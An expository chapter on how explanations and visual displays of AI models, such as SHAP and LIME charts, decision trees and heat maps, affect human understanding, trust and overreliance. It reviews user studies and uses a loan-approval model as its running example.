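All these experiments used explanations that fit on a screen. A language model is far larger. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) uses the example of a model with 7 billion parameters, very small by 2026 standards, with each parameter stored in 8 bits. Such a model takes up 56 billion bits.

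People read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, and the average word has 4.6 characters. At 7 bits per character, the calculation is

238 × 4.6 × 7 ≈ 7,700 bits a minute, or about 4 billion bits a year.

Reading the whole model without sleeping would therefore take 56 ÷ 4 = 14 years. Remembering it is even less feasible. Suzuki and Wang cite the world record for reciting pi, which is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits. The model is about 240,000 times that size.

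The figure supports only a modest conclusion, because the number of bits measures how much storage something needs, not how hard it is to understand. Suzuki and Wang themselves give the example of the pair "01" repeated a million times, a string of two million characters that anyone can understand from one line of code. Someone who spent the 14 years reading the weights in order could still be unable to say why the model gave a particular answer, because a single weight rarely means anything on its own.

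The calculation rules out an explanation that consists of the entire model. Suzuki and Wang go further and prove that no short account can be completely faithful to a model that performs well in a complex setting. This theoretical limit matters most for judging how far people can oversee AI. Suzuki and Wang conclude that explanations should cover the parts that matter for a given use. The loan officer, for example, doesn't need to know every output the model could produce. A question such as "Would one fewer missed payment have changed this decision?" has a one-word answer, however many parameters the model has.

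So explanations have to be selective, and whoever builds one decides what to leave out. We can't tell from the 14-year figure whether a good selection exists for a given question, or whether a particular method has found it.

### How a diagram saves work

Once someone has chosen what to show, the layout determines how much of the remaining work the reader has to do mentally. Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram Is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, call two displays informationally equivalent if a reader could work out everything in either one from the other. The displays are also computationally equivalent if the reader can draw the same conclusions from both with about the same effort. A table and a chart of the same numbers are usually informationally equivalent but not computationally equivalent.

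One of their examples is a physics problem about weights hanging from ropes and pulleys. In a written version, one sentence might say that a rope runs over a certain pulley, and another, ten lines later, might say what hangs from the rope. To take a step in the solution, the reader has to search for the sentence that mentions the same rope while remembering why they are looking for it. In a diagram, the rope, the pulley and the weight are next to each other, so the reader can follow the rope to find what the next step requires.

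A diagram helps only if it groups the things the reader will need at the same time, and only if the reader knows how to use it. If a display showed a tangle of arrows between internal features, with related features at opposite edges of the screen, the reader would have to do all the searching that diagrams are supposed to save.

In the lending case, the simplest way a display can take over mental work is to keep information in view so that the officer doesn't have to remember it. If the explanation is on one screen and the application on another, the officer has to remember figures while switching between them.

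A display can also let people see an answer they would otherwise have to search for. For example, a chart can show the largest negative contribution as the longest bar on the left.

How accurately people read a chart depends on how it shows quantities. In *Graphical Perception*, William Cleveland and Robert McGill (1984) asked people to estimate how large one value was compared with another in different charts. People were most accurate when comparing positions along a common scale, as with dots or bars that start from the same line. They did worse with lengths that started in different places, and their errors were about twice as large for angles, as in a pie chart, as for positions on a common scale. Cleveland and McGill ranked area below these, and shading and colour near the bottom. Heat maps rely on colour, so they are much better at showing where something is than how much of it there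 is.

Layout can also do some of the grouping. *Flexibility in data interpretation* describes how people read a relationship between several data points as a single visual feature. The gap between the tops of two bars shows a difference, and the curve of a line shows whether a trend is speeding up. The reader may take in that feature without reading the separate values, which a table doesn't allow. The chunk is already on the page, so readers don't have to learn it first, as they had to learn "windy".

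Finally, a display can show a rule that the numbers have to obey. The attribution scores must lead from the average score to the applicant's score:

0.74 + 0.03 − 0.04 + 0.06 − 0.15 − 0.02 = 0.62

If a chart starts at 0.74 and each bar begins where the previous one ended, the last bar should finish at 0.62. If someone has left out a variable, the bars stop short and the officer can see the gap without doing any sums. But Shapley methods force the scores to add up, so even a complete display may misrepresent what the network did.

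### Overview first

A reader still can't hold thousands of items in mind, so designers of displays for large collections often follow a rule from Ben Shneiderman's *The Eyes Have It* (1996): "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". A bank's auditor might begin with a plot of all applicants by score, narrow it to those who just missed the threshold, and then open one application to see its five attribution scores. At each step the auditor considers only a few things and can return to the rest.

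Shneiderman based the rule on his experience of building such systems, not on a controlled comparison. Following it can also strain the auditor's memory, because each new view may replace the previous one. Keeping a small version of the overview on the screen reduces this problem.

A harder problem is that people look for details only where the overview gives them a reason to. If the plot colours applicants by score and not by postcode, an auditor may never find out that the model treats some areas differently. The designer of an overview therefore chooses what to leave out, much as the designer of an explanation does, and should be able to defend that choice.

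### What plant operators learned from better displays

The most thorough tests of displays that show rules come from process control, where people run power stations and chemical plants from a control room. Operators have procedures for the faults that engineers foresaw, but the dangerous faults are often unexpected. In *Ecological Interface Design*, Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen (1992) proposed displays that show the physical laws governing a plant, along with the state of its equipment. Even an unexpected fault will break one of the relationships that hold when the plant is working.

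Vicente and his colleagues tested the idea on a simulated plant called DURESS. Pumps, valves and heaters supply two tanks, and the operator has to deliver enough water from each tank at the right temperature. One group of operators used a conventional display, which showed the equipment settings and each tank's water level and temperature. Another used a display that also showed how much water and heat were entering and leaving each tank. A line connected the water inflow to the outflow, and its slope showed how fast the water level should be changing.

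Suppose a tank is leaking, so its level isn't rising even though the valves let in more water than they let out. With the conventional display, operators have to work out the expected level from the valve settings and notice that the actual level doesn't match. With the other display, they can see the mismatch because the line slopes one way and the level doesn't follow. They can also see that the problem is with the water and not the heat, which narrows down the possible causes.

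Klaus Christoffersen, Christopher Hunter and Vicente had a small group of people operate the simulation almost daily for six months, and reported the results in a series of papers from 1996 to 1998. On normal runs, people using the ecological and conventional displays were about equally fast on average, though those with the conventional display were occasionally much slower than usual. When something broke, people with the ecological display tended to detect the fault sooner and diagnose it more accurately.

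In a small group, chance differences between people can affect the results, however long each person practises. The ecological display also showed more information than the conventional one, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the extra measurements from the benefit of drawing them well.

Later work showed that the gain depends on several conditions. Catherine Burns and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Nuclear Process Control*, tested such displays with licensed operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant. The displays improved operators' awareness of the plant's state in events its designers had not planned for, but made no clear difference in events they had. Operators have procedures for familiar faults, so they have less need to reason about the plant.

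The display also needs good measurements. In *Minimal Instrumentation May Compromise Failure Diagnosis With an Ecological Interface*, Dal Vernon Reising and Penelope Sanderson (2004) used a simulated pasteurising plant with either a full or a minimal set of sensors. The ecological display helped people diagnose failures with the full set but not with the minimal one. When a sensor is missing, a display has to calculate its value from other sensors, assuming that the equipment between them is working. If that equipment has failed, the display shows a normal plant or puts the fault in the wrong place.

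The operators also have to think about what they see. In the six-month study, those who reflected on how the plant responded came to understand it well. Others learned to control it by the shapes on the screen, and their knowledge stayed shallow despite the better display.

### Which of these conditions hold for a neural network

A developer with access to a network can record every number inside it, without noise or broken sensors, but most of those numbers don't correspond to anything a person has a name for. Researchers have to estimate the internal features that represent concepts such as "Texas" or "stripes", and the estimates are incomplete. Readers of an attribution graph are therefore more like plant operators with too few sensors, because part of what they see depends on assumptions that may fail in the unusual cases they care about.

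Some readers can get feedback more easily than others. In DURESS, an operator could turn a valve and watch the tank respond within minutes. A developer can similarly change an input or an internal feature and rerun the model. The loan officer usually can't do this and will wait years to learn whether an applicant repaid. If the bank declined the loan, the officer never finds out. A display could let officers change an input and see the new score, which would teach them how the model behaves, though not whether it is right.

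The largest difference is in the rules. Engineers knew that water doesn't vanish from a tank long before anyone designed a display around that fact, but nobody has a comparable law for how a trained network should combine debt and income. The rules people know exactly are the network's multiplications and additions, and these hold even when its answer is wrong. A display that checked them all would show no fault while the model declined good applicants.

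Developers can build some rules into the lending model, such as that an extra missed payment never raises the score. If a chart of the score against missed payments then slopes upwards, something has gone wrong. In a network without that guarantee, an upward slope might be a fault or might reflect a real pattern among past borrowers, and a reader can't tell which from the chart alone.

Other rules come from lending and hold whatever the network does. In the earlier example, a clerk types debt payments of £6,000 a month instead of £600, which makes £72,000 a year for someone who earns £38,000. A chart of yearly debt payments against income, with a line where the two are equal, would put this applicant far on the wrong side of the line, and an officer could spot the error before looking at any attribution scores. Such a chart can show that the input is probably wrong, but not what the network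 did with it.

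## Showing which inputs mattered with charts, rules and heat maps

A bar chart of input attributions is harder to read than it looks, because the meaning of a bar depends on how the method calculated it. Bars from LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, can look alike but mean different things.

### How LIME and SHAP calculate a bar

LIME makes many altered copies of the case it is explaining. For the declined applicant, one copy might have an income of £36,000 and another might have three missed payments. LIME runs the lending model on every copy and fits a simple formula to the scores, giving the most influence to the copies most like the real applicant. The formula has one weight for each input variable. If the weight for missed payments is −0.08, one more missed payment lowers the score by about 0.08 for people similar to this applicant.

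If the model's score changes sharply near this applicant, a formula with fixed weights can't reproduce that change, and the bars can differ depending on which copies count as similar.

SHAP uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the average score and the applicant's score among the variables. It measures how the average score moves as it fixes each variable at the applicant's value. Until it fixes a variable, SHAP fills it in with values from other applicants and averages the results. Suppose a smaller version of the lending model used only income and existing debt:

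| What SHAP fixes at this applicant's values | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.74 |
| Income only | 0.76 |
| Debt only | 0.69 |
| Income and debt | 0.73 |

If SHAP fixes debt first, the score falls by 0.05, from 0.74 to 0.69. If it fixes income first, debt lowers the score by only 0.03, from 0.76 to 0.73. SHAP averages the two orders:

Debt: (−0.05 − 0.03) / 2 = −0.04

Income: (+0.02 + 0.04) / 2 = +0.03

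The contributions add up to −0.01, the gap between 0.74 and 0.73. With all five variables, SHAP averages over more orders in the same way.

The table shows an interaction between debt and income that can't be seen in the two bars. Their separate effects would bring the score to 0.74 − 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.71, but the model gives 0.73. The extra 0.02 arises because debt lowers the score less at this applicant's income than it does on average. SHAP gives half of it to each variable, so the bars show −0.04 for debt and +0.03 for income.

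In the full model, the bar of −0.15 for missed payments compares this applicant with the average one, so it doesn't predict the effect of a clean record. It also doesn't show that missed payments matter most for other applicants, or that missing payments causes people to default later. A LIME bar of the same length would show how the model's output responds to small changes in this applicant's data, so the chart's axis label should state what the applicant is compared with.

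### Six ways to draw the same scores

In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) studied how much the visual design of an explanation matters. They trained a model to recommend loans based on age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. The model was biased and recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women in the test data.

The 438 participants, most of them not experts, each saw the same seven scenarios in one of six kinds of chart. One scenario showed a man and a woman who differed only in sex, and just one of them got the loan. Participants answered questions about what the model would decide, which variable mattered most and which variables pushed the decision each way. They also rated how fair the model was and how much they trusted it. Higher numbers in the table mean more correct answers, more perceived bias and more trust.

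| Chart | What the reader sees | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Bars to either side of a line, with the probability of each outcome | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | Bars that step from the average to the final score | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | One strip, with positive and negative contributions meeting at the score | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
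| ELI5 | A coloured table of contributions | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | A graph for each variable, showing how the score would change with it | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | A rule under which the outcome stays the same, with examples | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The charts all showed the same contributions in the same order, so the results reflect how the charts were drawn and don't show that LIME calculates better scores than SHAP.

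People understood the first four charts much better than the other two because the first four showed the size and direction of each contribution directly, while readers had to infer these from the others. But the questions favoured the first four. A ceteris-paribus profile shows what would happen if a variable changed, and none of the questions were about that.

Participants also said which parts of the charts helped them most and least. Colour was the most popular, with 186 people calling it helpful for understanding the model and 31 calling it unhelpful. But people found SHAP's use of red for positive and blue for negative counterintuitive. Few saw a use for the average score from which the bars start. An auditor needs that score to check that the bars add up, but an applicant can probably do without it.

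### Why people trusted the biased model less

People who understood the model better trusted it less. The correlation was modest (−0.28), with comprehension accounting for about 8% of the variation in trust. Statistically, perceived bias explained nearly all of the link. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying the two gives about 0.63 fewer points of trust for each extra point of comprehension. Among people who perceived the same amount of bias, comprehension had no clear effect on trust.

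Lower trust was the right response because the model treated men and women differently. A bank that chose among the six charts by how much readers trusted the model would have picked the ceteris-paribus profiles, which readers understood second worst.

A follow-up experiment supports this reading. Two new groups saw the same style of chart. One group's chart showed the biased model, and the other's showed a model trained to approve people at similar rates across sexes and age groups. Trust was 0.44 standard deviations higher for the fairer model, so understanding a model doesn't by itself reduce trust.

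In another experiment, two groups saw charts of the same biased model. One group's chart showed extra graphs when the reader pointed at a variable, while the other's was stripped down, without even axes. People with the busier chart perceived less bias (by 0.27 standard deviations) and trusted the model more (by 0.20), although they understood it almost equally well. A company could therefore make a biased model look fairer by adding accurate information to its chart.

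The smaller effects are less certain than they look. With only about 75 people per chart, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations could easily be due to chance. Kaufman and colleagues report p-values below 0.001, which suggests that they counted each person's answers to the seven scenarios as if they came from different people. The difference between the biased and fair models is larger, so it is more believable.

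Participants could spot the bias because sex was one of the inputs. If a model had learned a similar pattern from occupation alone, its chart would have no bar for sex, and a reader could understand every bar without noticing the bias.

### Rules or weights

Attribution bars show results already calculated for one applicant. A designer can instead show a simple model that imitates the network for every applicant, such as a decision tree, whose branches are rules, or a list of weights that the reader multiplies by the applicant's values. Earlier studies differed on which of the two is easier to use.

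In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared rules and weights as explanations in a study of 340 people. Participants saw a decision tree, weights or a mixture of the two. Each person first made 40 predictions, with feedback, of how a small neural network would classify wines or mushrooms from six measurements. They then did 40 counterfactual tasks, in which they had to change one measurement to flip the network's output. They could see the explanation in some trials but not in others.

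Trees worked well only while people could see them. Hiding the tree reduced accuracy from 78.7% to 63.9% for mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% for wine. Hiding the weights made no clear difference. When neither group could see its explanation, people who had learned the weights for wine scored 72.3%, well above the 63.9% for those who had learned the tree. For mushrooms, where the measurements had less straightforward effects, people who could see the tree scored 13 points higher than those who could see the weights.

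People found the counterfactual task harder. On wine they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with trees, while on mushrooms there was no clear difference. The tasks always came in the same order. Another 300 people had failed a screening test, so the figures cover only people who had already shown that they could follow the display.

To explain the results, the researchers built CoXAM, a computer model of a reader. It stores each weight or part of a tree as an item in memory. Items the reader has used more often and more recently are easier to recall. Each past use contributes one divided by the square root of the number of seconds since then, so a use 4 seconds ago contributes 0.5 and one 100 seconds ago contributes 0.1. CoXAM adds random noise to the logarithm of the total, and if the result is too low, it fails to recall the item.

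This helps explain why hidden trees are harder to use. At every step, the reader has to recall a variable, its threshold and the next branch, and one mistake can make the rest of the path wrong. Someone who has forgotten the exact weights can still use a rough sense of which measurements push the output up or down.

CoXAM also chooses a reading strategy by trading accuracy against time:

value = chance of a correct answer − γ × expected time

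Here γ (gamma) is how much the reader minds spending time. For wine, CoXAM's estimates favoured the tree when both explanations were available. Following the tree took 9.1 seconds, compared with 11.1 for roughly weighing up the measurements, which was slightly more accurate. In the counterfactual task, CoXAM estimated that people with trees used the least accurate strategy, repeating an earlier change, in about 43% of trials.

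CoXAM's accuracy in forward simulation was typically within 1.8 points of people's across the experiment's conditions, but the researchers had fitted it to those same people's answers, and predicting how new people would do is a harder test. Bin Rawshan and colleagues recommend using CoXAM to find likely misreadings before a user study, not to replace one.

Their analysis also found that larger counterfactual changes succeeded more often, probably because the simple models' cut-offs between outcomes differed from the network's. If a decision tree sets the cut-off for debt payments at £500 a month, an applicant who reduces them to £499 may still be declined. A display that offers such advice should first run the changed application through the network itself.

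### Simplifying curves

One weight per variable is a poor description if, for example, income matters a lot up to £50,000 and hardly at all above that. A line graph can show this change, but a page of wiggly graphs is hard to take in. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) smooths some curves, replaces others with a single weight and drops the least useful variables.

Researchers measured cognitive load by counting the visual chunks in a chart. A curve that rises, falls and rises again has three. They timed 305 people studying different charts and estimated that a weight drawn as a lollipop (a dot on a stick) takes about 0.69 times as much effort as one chunk of a curve. Two three-chunk curves and four lollipops would count as 6 + 4 × 0.69 ≈ 8.8 chunks. The statistical model explained only about a third of the variation in reading time, so the count is better for comparing drafts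 of a chart than for predicting how long one person will need.

In the main experiment, nearly 400 people each studied one of three explanations of a model that predicted house prices from up to 12 variables. One used only lollipops, one used only curves, and the simplified version used both. People read the simplified version about as quickly as the lollipops and remembered it about as well. People with the full curves read more slowly and remembered less. But they were the most accurate at working out how much the price would change if a variable changed, and people with the lollipops were the least accurate. One participant complained that the weights left too much of the maths to the reader.

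Curves can still be useful despite the poor result for ceteris-paribus profiles in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment. A loan officer can use bars to see what lowered an applicant's score, and a curve to see how a different income would change it.

Abdul and colleagues chose a simplified model that was about as accurate as the full one, but such a model isn't always available. Only about one in five of the people who started the study passed its chart-reading test, so ordinary applicants may struggle with any of the three displays. Simplifying is also risky when the network is already in use, because smoothing out a strange dip in a curve may hide the fault an auditor is looking for.

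### Heat maps and colour

*See What I Mean?* tested whether colour choice affects how well people read heat maps of input attributions. Its 455 participants each saw 16 photographs, shown with a classifier's label and a heat map, and judged whether each label was right. The heat maps used three colour schemes: blue-white-red, a softer blue-to-red scheme called Coolwarm, and Cividis, which was designed for people with colour vision deficiency.

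Participants were right 51.4% of the time, close to chance, but their average confidence was 73%. Accuracy didn't differ clearly between the colour schemes, but with nearly everyone guessing, the test couldn't have shown which colours help.

The task may have been the problem. A heat map can highlight the fish in a photograph labelled "tench" whether the label is right or wrong. In the manufacturing study described earlier, by contrast, a coloured patch could lead experts to a defect they knew how to recognise.

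Seventy-eight participants reported a visual impairment, 55 of them colour blindness. They were about as accurate as the others but felt less confident and found the task more effortful. Cividis didn't close these gaps. The reported gaps were larger with Cividis and Coolwarm than with blue-white-red, but the ranking of the schemes is doubtful because some of the larger gaps had weaker p-values, which suggests that fewer people contributed to them. It is safer to conclude that an accessible colour scheme doesn't guarantee an accessible explanation. Designers can avoid depending on colour in a bar chart by printing plus and minus signs and putting positive and negative bars on opposite sides.

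### Conclusions that a chart doesn't support

People can read a chart correctly and still draw conclusions it doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people and four types of explanation: the structure of the model, a map of where its decisions change, a counterfactual, and the importance of each variable. The models were simple and transparent, so the explanations were accurate and any mistakes came from how people read them.

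For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it showed and another about something it left out. They understood the decision maps and variable importance best, but also drew unsupported conclusions from them most often. People who made this mistake were more confident than those who recognised the limits of the explanation. Participants who correctly understood what an explanation showed were also more confident than those who didn't, so confidence was a useful sign of comprehension only for what the explanation included.

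For example, the declined applicant learns from a counterfactual that one missed payment instead of two would have changed the decision, and concludes that missed payments were the main reason. That conclusion is correct here, but the counterfactual doesn't prove it, because a smaller loan might also have raised the score above 0.70, even though the amount requested contributed only −0.02.

People also risk drawing conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. Chromik and colleagues found people using explanations of single loans to draw conclusions about the whole model, and Xuan and colleagues found people using explanations of the whole model to draw conclusions about single cases.

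One remedy is to pair explanations so that each supplies what people tend to guess wrongly from the other. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, list what common types show and leave out. These are some of them:

| Explanation | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Input attributions for one case | How much each variable contributed | Interactions, and what matters across all cases |
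| Counterfactual | A change that would alter this decision | How the same change would affect other decisions |
| Curve for one variable, averaged over all cases | The variable's overall effect | Interactions, and its effect in a particular case |
| Tree that imitates the model | Approximate rules for all cases | How closely the tree matches the model |

Two explanations work well together when the second adds new information but shares enough with the first for the reader to connect them. Attributions and a counterfactual for the same applicant work well together. Decision rules and a counterfactual overlap too much, since both show which values lead to which outcome. A counterfactual and a ranking of variables across all applicants have too little in common.

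This framework has not yet been tested with users. Hase and Bansal found no clear benefit from combining parts of four explanations, and the extra graphs made the loan model's bias less noticeable. A second view should therefore help readers answer a question they get wrong without it.

### Choosing a display for the lending model

The loan officer's main chart could be a waterfall with all five bars, from 0.74 to 0.62, and a line at the 0.70 threshold. A model with 40 inputs would need a chart that shows only the largest few bars and combines the rest. The designer should combine the remaining positive contributions in one bar and the negative ones in another, because contributions of +0.10 and −0.10 would cancel out in a single bar.

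If officers also need to predict the model's decisions in general, a small tree of rules suits a model with sharp thresholds, as long as they can keep the tree on screen while they use it. Weights suit a model with steadier effects and are easier to use from memory. The display should also show how often the tree or weights agree with the network.

One counterfactual below the bars would also help: "With one missed payment instead of two, the score would be 0.71 and the bank would approve." The applicant may need only this sentence and the one or two largest reasons for the decision.

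The chart should also include a notice of only its most important limits, since a full list would overwhelm the reader. For the officer, two sentences may be enough: "These bars compare this applicant with the average applicant. They do not show how the score would change if one item changed." Even a short notice doesn't help officers who only glance at the chart, as practitioners sometimes do with SHAP charts. A tester could check whether officers have understood the notice by asking how much the score would rise if both missed payments disappeared, with "the bars don't show this" as one of the possible answers.

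## Getting readers to examine an explanation

A loan officer who sees that missed payments have the longest bar may take that as the reason for the decision and move on. This is usually sensible, because nobody has time to examine everything. The economist Herbert Simon called it satisficing, which means looking until an answer seems good enough and then stopping. It goes wrong when the answer isn't good enough, and a polished chart can make this more likely because the reader finds a believable answer within seconds.

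### Faster and less accurate

*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) tested whether explanation tools lead professionals to satisfice (accept what seems good enough). The 119 participants had worked with machine learning for a little over three years on average. Each received a notebook (a web page with data and runnable code) containing a model that used census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

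One group had no explanation tool and had to write code to make any charts. Two groups had static charts, either from SHAP or from a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each variable. The other two had interactive dashboards, either Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard or Google's What-If Tool, which let them filter the data and edit a person's details. Everyone answered the same five multiple-choice questions.

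| Group | Minutes taken | Correct answers | Effort (1 to 7) | Hints used (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 19.7 | 59% | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| GAM charts | 3.9 | 44% | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| SHAP charts | 4.6 | 42% | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Explanation Dashboard | 3.3 | 41% | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| What-If Tool | 4.6 | 42% | 4.7 | 3.5 |

Kaur and colleagues report that people using static charts spent one-fifth as much time and were 17 percentage points less accurate (42% versus 59%).

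Kaur and colleagues had expected the dashboards to make people think harder. Instead, people using them were as quick and as inaccurate as those with static charts. Dashboard users rated the work as clearly more tiring than those with static charts did, though not clearly more than those with no tool. One participant called the What-If Tool "extremely burdensome to navigate". Kaur and colleagues suggest that people with static charts stopped early because everything looked obvious, while people with dashboards stopped because they were fed up.

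In one question, participants saw a chart of the contributions for one person, with the prediction cropped out, and had to say what the model had predicted and why. The model had predicted an income above $50,000, because the positive contributions outweighed the negative ones. Participants had to add up the bars to reject two plausible wrong answers. One pointed to the negative bar for the intercept, the starting value that the model gives everyone. Someone looking for a striking bar may choose this answer, although the bar gives no information about this particular person. The other was that the person earned less because they had never married, which a reader could choose from general beliefs about income without looking at the chart.

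The results don't clearly show satisficing. Two of the five answers to each question counted as correct, so random guessing would score 40%, and all four groups with tools scored between 41% and 44%. Three of the five answers were meant to look plausible, and the groups with tools chose one of those 60% of the time, which is also what guessing would produce. Some participants may have settled for the first plausible answer, but others may have hardly tried, since everyone who finished received the same $25 gift card.

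The group without a tool could still use charts. For the question about the cropped prediction, they could see the same chart by clicking on a hint. They also spent part of their extra time reading documentation and writing code. So the experiment mainly compares people who had to fetch or build a chart with people who were given one, and the first group did better.

Experience didn't clearly protect people from satisficing. Participants who answered more questions correctly tended to be less confident in their answers and more likely to suspect errors in the data. They also gave lower ratings to real uses of the data and model, such as a bank's loan decisions. These correlations were modest and came from an exploratory analysis, but they fit the earlier evidence that people's ratings are a poor guide to their comprehension.

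### Making people think first

If people do better when they have to work for an explanation, designers can add some of that work. Cognitive forcing does this by interrupting people as they make a decision so that they think the case through. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might have to complete a checklist or rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forms of cognitive forcing, which prompts people to think about an AI's suggestion rather than simply accept it, on 199 people online. Participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a photographed meal with one that tasted similar but had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained how many carbohydrates each would save and how similar it would taste. On a quarter of the questions, the AI picked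 the wrong ingredient to remove.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to choose their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button. The table combines these three forcing designs because their results did not clearly differ.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
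| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation immediately did far worse than people working alone. Forcing people to examine the explanation recovered less than half of that drop in performance.

Forcing didn't raise the overall score because people also made less use of good suggestions. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people in the forcing designs chose correctly about 67% of the time, compared with 72% of people who saw the suggestion immediately. If those rough figures held elsewhere, forcing would gain 19 points on cases where the AI is wrong and lose 5 where it is right. With p as the share of cases the AI gets wrong, the two balance when

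19 × p = 5 × (1 − p), so p = 5/24 ≈ 0.21.

Forcing would therefore improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about a fifth of the time. A bank with a better model might still want forcing if missing a bad decision is much worse than overruling a good one. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is most likely to help. For the lending model, those might be applicants close to the 0.70 threshold.

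Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. Across all participants, trust and willingness to use the system fell only slightly, and the drops may be due to chance. The drops were clearer in the half of the sample with a high need for cognition, meaning people who enjoy mental effort. Their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and their willingness to use the system from 3.75 to 3.44.

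People who enjoy mental effort again seemed to benefit most from forcing. Their acceptance of the AI's wrong choices fell from 77% to 57%. Among people who enjoy effort less, it fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that wasn't statistically clear. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups, but the evidence is mixed. When the AI was wrong, correct choices of the ingredient to remove rose by similar amounts in both groups (21 and 17 points). Choices that also got the best replacement right rose more in the first group (from 2% to 11%) than in the second (from 3% to 6%).

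Researchers have since tried cognitive forcing on other kinds of work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies it to writing with an AI and examines trust, overreliance and people's own sense of how critically they thought. According to the paper, too much interruption can add cognitive load and worsen performance.

In the lending case, the officer could record "approve" or "decline" before the score appears. Buçinca and colleagues' experiment took about 15 minutes, so it can't show whether, after several months, an officer would still think about that first answer or just click something to see the score.

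### Two experiments that seem to disagree

Two sets of experiments give conflicting evidence on whether a good explanation is enough to make people check the AI. If it were, forcing them to check would be unnecessary.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed that earlier studies had used AI systems more accurate than the people they were helping, so explanations could improve results simply by persuading people to follow the AI. For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), they chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school entrance exam. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and its confidence level. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted text in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

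On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of that answer. Explanations made no clear difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, people accepted more of the AI's answers when they saw explanations, so they did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong.

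The book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged one, people who saw explanations were 5 points more accurate than people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Most people could judge these reviews correctly without help, and they learned after each one whether they had been right, so they may have noticed the AI's mistakes and stopped relying on it.

Bansal and colleagues also analysed participants' descriptions of how they had used the AI. Among people who saw explanations, 42% mentioned using them, often to read faster, but only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning.

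In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that whether people check an AI's explanation depends on how much effort checking takes. They ran five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong a fifth of the time. Its explanation was a path drawn on the maze, and whenever the suggested exit was wrong, the path went through a wall.

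In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the suggested exit. The path made no clear difference in the small and medium mazes. In a small maze, people could find the exit almost as easily as they could check the path. Explanations written as a list of directions, such as "left, left, up", didn't reduce overreliance at any maze size, because following the list was hard work too.

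Other experiments changed how easy mistakes were to see and how much people earned for correct answers. When the part of the path beyond the wall was blue, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents instead of one cent for each maze they got right.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain Bansal and colleagues' results with the same reasoning. Reading an argument for an answer to a logic question takes about as much effort as working out the answer, so people have little reason to check. The lending case shows how much the time per check matters. Suppose the model makes a mistake on 1 application in 20, and checking the explanation catches half of its mistakes. The officer has to check 40 applications for each mistake caught, which takes 80 minutes at two minutes a check, or 10 minutes at 15 seconds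 a check.

The difference also depends on whether the reader can see the mistake, not only on how much effort checking takes. In one review from Bansal and colleagues' study, the highlighted opening was positive but the ending was negative. Highlights are quick to read, but someone who checked only those words would find good support for the AI's wrong answer. They would have to read the whole review to find the mistake.

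| Task and explanation | Effort of checking | Can the reader see a mistake? | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, path drawn on it | Much less than solving it | Yes, the path crosses a wall | Fell |
| Small maze, path drawn on it | About the same as solving it | Yes | No clear change |
| Large maze, path in words | High | Only by tracing each step | No clear change |
| Logic question, written argument | About the same as answering it | Often not | Rose |
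| Beer review, highlighted words | Low for the highlights, higher for the whole review | Often not from the highlights | Rose |

The experiments also used different comparison groups. The comparison group in Bansal et al. saw the AI's confidence, which already gave people a reason to doubt some answers, while the one in Vasconcelos et al. saw only the suggested exit. But the findings are compatible. Explanations reduce overreliance when checking them takes much less effort than doing the task, a mistake is visible in the explanation, and the reader has something to gain from finding it.

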